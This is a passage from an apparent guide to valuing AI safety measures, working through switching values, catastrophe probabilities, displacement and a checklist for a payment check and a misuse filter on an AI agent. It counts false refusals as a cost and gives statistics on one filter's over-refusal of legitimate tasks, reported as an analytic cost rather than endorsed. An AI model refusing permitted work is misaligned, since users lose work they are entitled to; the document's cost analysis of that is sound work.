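| Cost per false refusal | $0.40 | $0.20 to $0.80 | +$2 million to −$7 million | $0.33 |
| Severe incidents averted | 1 | 0 to 3 | −$4 million to +$5 million | 1.33 |
| Minor incidents averted | 200,000 | 100,000 to 300,000 | −$5 million to +$3 million | 225,000 |
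| Value per minor incident | $40 | $30 to $50 | −$3 million to +$1 million | $45 |
| Moderate incidents averted | 800 | 600 to 1,000 | −$2 million to $0 | 1,000 |
| Direct cost | $10 million | $9.5 million to $11 million | −$0.5 million to −$2 million | $9 million |

The direct cost needs the smallest percentage change for the programme to break even, but the company knows that figure well and it is unlikely to be 10% too high. The time wasted by each false refusal matters much more. The programme breaks even if that time is 30 seconds instead of 36, and the company could probably find out which is closer by studying a sample of users for a few weeks.

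Analysts often draw the ranges as a tornado chart, with one horizontal bar per input and the longest at the top. *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021) reproduces one for new protective clothing for wildland firefighters. The expected net benefit was $13.6 million, but estimates ranged from $6.4 million to $43.7 million, mainly because nobody knew how much the clothing would reduce injuries and deaths or how many firefighters would wear it.

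Changing one input at a time also shows which inputs have little effect. The cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues uses Claude Mythos Preview's success rate in the simulated attack. Substituting the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a third as high, lowers the added harm from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion a year, a small change compared with the tenfold spread from the baseline.

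### Adding a catastrophe

Now suppose the agent could contribute to a catastrophe that costs $50 billion, and that the programme cuts its yearly probability by a tenth. "Estimating severe harms that have not yet happened" covers where such figures might come from. The extra benefit is:

yearly probability × 1/10 × $50 billion

| Yearly probability without the programme | Extra benefit | Net value |
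| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | +$4 million |

The programme breaks even at 1 in 5,000, a threshold that still needs evidence behind it (see "Break-even analysis when the benefits are unknown").

The one-tenth reduction is as much of a guess as the probability. The break-even probability rises to 1 in 500 if the programme removes only 1% of the risk, and falls to 1 in 25,000 if it removes half. In each case the programme has to lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, and it may be easier to ask experts about that single figure than about the probability and the reduction separately.

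### Correcting for displacement and optimism

Some users whose tasks the programme blocks will take them to another company's agent. Suppose 30% of the averted minor harms recur there. The benefit from minor incidents falls from $8 million to $5.6 million, and the net value without the catastrophe falls from minus $1 million to minus $3.4 million. Then:

break-even probability = $3.4 million ÷ (1/10 × $50 billion) ≈ 1 in 1,470

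Correcting the estimate of the most trivial harms more than triples the required probability of catastrophe. A careful estimate of displacement could therefore improve this valuation more than further debate about the catastrophe.

Optimism has a similar effect. HM Treasury requires officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates, because past appraisals have been systematically too optimistic. The size of the adjustment should come from the organisation's own record of forecasts and outcomes. In the Treasury's example of an unusual civil engineering project, the adjustment adds 66% to a £100 million cost.

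An AI company could calculate its own adjustment by comparing the expected and actual results of its earlier safety programmes. If that record justified adding 10% to the direct cost and taking 10% off the measured benefits, the net value without the catastrophe would be minus $3.5 million even with no displacement. The rest of the example leaves out both corrections.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

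Nobody at the company knows whether the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually handle this kind of uncertainty with narrative or a few scenarios, without assigning explicit probabilities. A distribution takes more work, but it lets the analyst calculate an expected net value.

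Suppose the company's experts settle on a median of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% range of a factor of 30 either way, from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 333. A lognormal distribution suits a range like this because it is symmetrical in multiples: the probability is as likely to be more than 30 times the median as it is to be less than a thirtieth of it. Its spread, σ, comes from the 95% range, and the mean follows from the spread:

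σ = ln(30) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 1.74

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4.5 in 10,000

The mean is four and a half times the median. Since the net value rises in proportion to the probability, the expected net value is simply the net value at the mean:

(4.5/10,000 × 1/10 × $50 billion) − $1 million ≈ +$1.25 million

Yet the programme is probably not worth its cost. It pays for itself only if the true probability is above 1 in 5,000, twice the median, and only about 34% of the distribution lies above that point.

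This 34% is the chance that the true risk is high enough to make the programme a good buy. It doesn't mean the company will see a benefit in 34% of years. The programme has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe in any one year, so the company will almost certainly never be able to tell from its accounts whether the decision was right.

### Why the mean and median disagree

At the median probability the programme loses $0.5 million, and at the mean it gains $1.25 million. The signs differ because the possible loss is limited and the possible gain is much larger. If the catastrophe is practically impossible, the company has wasted $1 million. If the yearly probability is 1 in 333, the programme is worth $14 million. Averaging over the whole distribution gives:

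- a 66% chance that the programme isn't worth its cost, with an average loss of $0.7 million
- a 34% chance that it is, with an average gain of $4.9 million

The median shows whether the programme's net value is more likely to be positive or negative, and the mean also accounts for the size of the gain or loss. A company that can easily afford to lose $1 million, and that makes many decisions of this kind, should generally use the mean. Dudley, Belzer and colleagues (2017) call the expected value the most important summary statistic for a risk-neutral government in *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis*.

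"Central estimate" can mean either number or a third. HM Treasury defines the term as the most likely value but also allows officials to use the expected value. For this distribution, the most likely probability is about 1 in 200,000, which gives a net value of minus $0.98 million. An analyst could honestly report minus $0.98 million, minus $0.5 million or plus $1.25 million as the central estimate, so a report should name the kind of average it uses.

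The best reason to distrust the mean is that it depends on the part of the distribution the experts know least about. The highest 5% of probabilities provide 54% of the expected benefit from preventing the catastrophe. About 41% of the benefit comes from probabilities above the experts' 95% range, so an analyst who looked only inside that range would miss it. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes.

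The mean also rises as the experts become less certain:

| 95% range around 1 in 10,000 | Mean probability | Expected net value | Chance the programme is worth its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 8,500 | −$0.4 million | 11% |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 5,000 | About $0 | 28% |
| Factor of 30 | 1 in 2,200 | +$1.25 million | 34% |
| Factor of 100 | 1 in 630 | +$6.9 million | 38% |

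The median is the same in every row, but the mean rises as the experts become less certain. An analyst could therefore justify the programme just by widening the range. The safeguard is to ask whether anyone would defend the top of the range. At 1 in 333, ten companies with similar agents would together face roughly a 3% chance every year of a $50 billion catastrophe. If the experts think that is absurd, the range is too wide and the mean is too high.

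The distribution also limits what further research is worth. If the company could learn the true probability before deciding, it would skip the programme whenever the probability was below 1 in 5,000. That would save it an average of about $450,000 a year, so it shouldn't pay more than that for a study of the probability alone.

### Letting everything vary at once

The 34% is correct only if every other input is exact, and the table of switching values shows that they aren't. Suppose the measured part of the result is minus $1 million, give or take $6 million, with a bell-shaped distribution. The expected net value is still $1.25 million, but the chance that the programme is worth its cost rises from 34% to just over half. The extra uncertainty brings the odds closer to even because the measured result was so close to zero.

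Analysts usually handle many uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. Baxter and colleagues found that US agencies commonly use 10,000 runs, and warn that estimates involving the tail of a distribution need more runs than estimates of the middle. In this example, 10,000 draws of the catastrophe's probability would usually give an expected net value accurate to within about $0.2 million. With only 100 draws, the typical error would be around $1 million, and the result could easily have the wrong sign.

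The simulation also has to draw related inputs together. For example, a stricter filter averts more incidents but causes more false refusals. If the simulation draws these two numbers separately, some runs will combine the many averted incidents of a strict filter with the few false refusals of a lax one. Adding up the worst case for every input can't replace the simulation, because the inputs are very unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

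### Valuing the two parts separately

So far the check on payments and deletions and the misuse filter have shared one total. Dudley and colleagues advise readers to look at each component of a rule, because one may provide most of the benefits while another causes most of the costs. Suppose the company's records allow this split:

| | Payment and deletion check | Misuse filter | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
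| Minor harm averted | $6.4 million | $1.6 million | $8 million |
| Moderate harm averted | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Severe harm averted | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Direct cost | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| False refusals | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $6 million |
| Net value without the catastrophe | +$2.2 million | −$3.2 million | −$1 million |

The check is worth having whatever one believes about catastrophes. If the filter provides all the protection against the catastrophe, it breaks even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 1,560, rather than 1 in 5,000. At the mean probability, the filter has an expected net loss of about $0.95 million.

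This changes the decision, because the whole programme has an expected net value of $1.25 million, while the check alone has a net value of $2.2 million. The programme's net value is positive only because the check's gains exceed the filter's losses.

The filter could still become worth having. It causes 12 million false refusals, and cutting them by a fifth without letting more misuse through would bring its expected net value to about zero. That seems achievable, given that Anthropic reduced the requests its filters block by about 55% between two versions of Fable 5. The company might launch the check now and the filter once it is more precise, although the agent would have less protection against the catastrophe in the meantime.

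### What to tell the decision-maker

The report should include both the plus $1.25 million and the 34%, because a manager who hears only the first will think the programme is a safe bet and one who hears only the second will think it is a bad one. It should also state the assumptions that explain the difference. Baxter and colleagues recommend giving the mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, among other statistics. When only the catastrophe's probability varies, those percentiles are minus $0.97 million and plus $7.7 million.

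A short summary for the company's managers might read:

Counting only the harms the company can measure, the programme costs about $1 million a year more than it saves, though the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than that gap. If the programme removes a tenth of the risk of a $50 billion catastrophe, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. The experts' median is 1 in 10,000, but their range is so wide that the expected net value is positive, at $1.25 million. More than half of the expected benefit from preventing the catastrophe comes from the highest 5% of their range. These figures assume that no harm moves to other companies' agents. The payment and deletion check is worth its cost on measured harms alone, while the misuse filter has a negative expected net value even after counting its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

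The summary should come with a list of anything the company couldn't price, such as the trust it would lose after a severe incident, and a note on who is affected by false refusals. These can decide a close case. In an imaginary pollution project, HM Treasury prefers an option worth £55 million, give or take £5 million, to one worth £60 million, give or take £20 million, because the £60 million option is riskier.

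Neither side then has a reason to oppose the check, and managers can focus on how likely the serious incident is when they debate the filter. Those who think 1 in 333 is a realistic probability should want the filter now, while those who think the experts' upper range is fanciful should wait for a version with fewer false refusals.

### A checklist for someone else's valuation

Dudley and colleagues wrote their guide for non-specialists who have to read regulatory analyses. The questions below adapt several of their tips to AI safety measures, using numbers from the example.

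1. **Is the benefit a difference between two harm rates?** The 200,000 averted minor incidents are 600,000 minus 400,000. A count of blocked tasks would have included 15 million false refusals.
2. **How much of the harm moves elsewhere?** If just 16% of the averted minor harms recur on other agents, the expected gain of $1.25 million disappears.
3. **Which severity band provides the value?** Minor incidents are 99.6% of the count and 53% of the measured benefit, while one severe incident that nobody can verify provides 20%.
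4. **Do the costs include those that users bear?** Without the $6 million for false refusals, the measured result would be plus $5 million.
5. **Does an hour have the same value on both sides?** The example uses $40 an hour for time lost to incidents and for time lost to false refusals.
6. **What would the reader have to believe about catastrophes?** Here it is a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000 and a reduction of a tenth. A valuation that gives only the first number is incomplete.
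7. **Is the headline figure a mean or a median?** The same distribution gives plus $1.25 million or minus $0.5 million.
8. **Does the answer depend on how wide the range is?** Narrowing it from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10 reduces the expected net value to about zero.
9. **Would each part pass on its own?** The total of minus $1 million combines a check worth plus $2.2 million with a filter worth minus $3.2 million.
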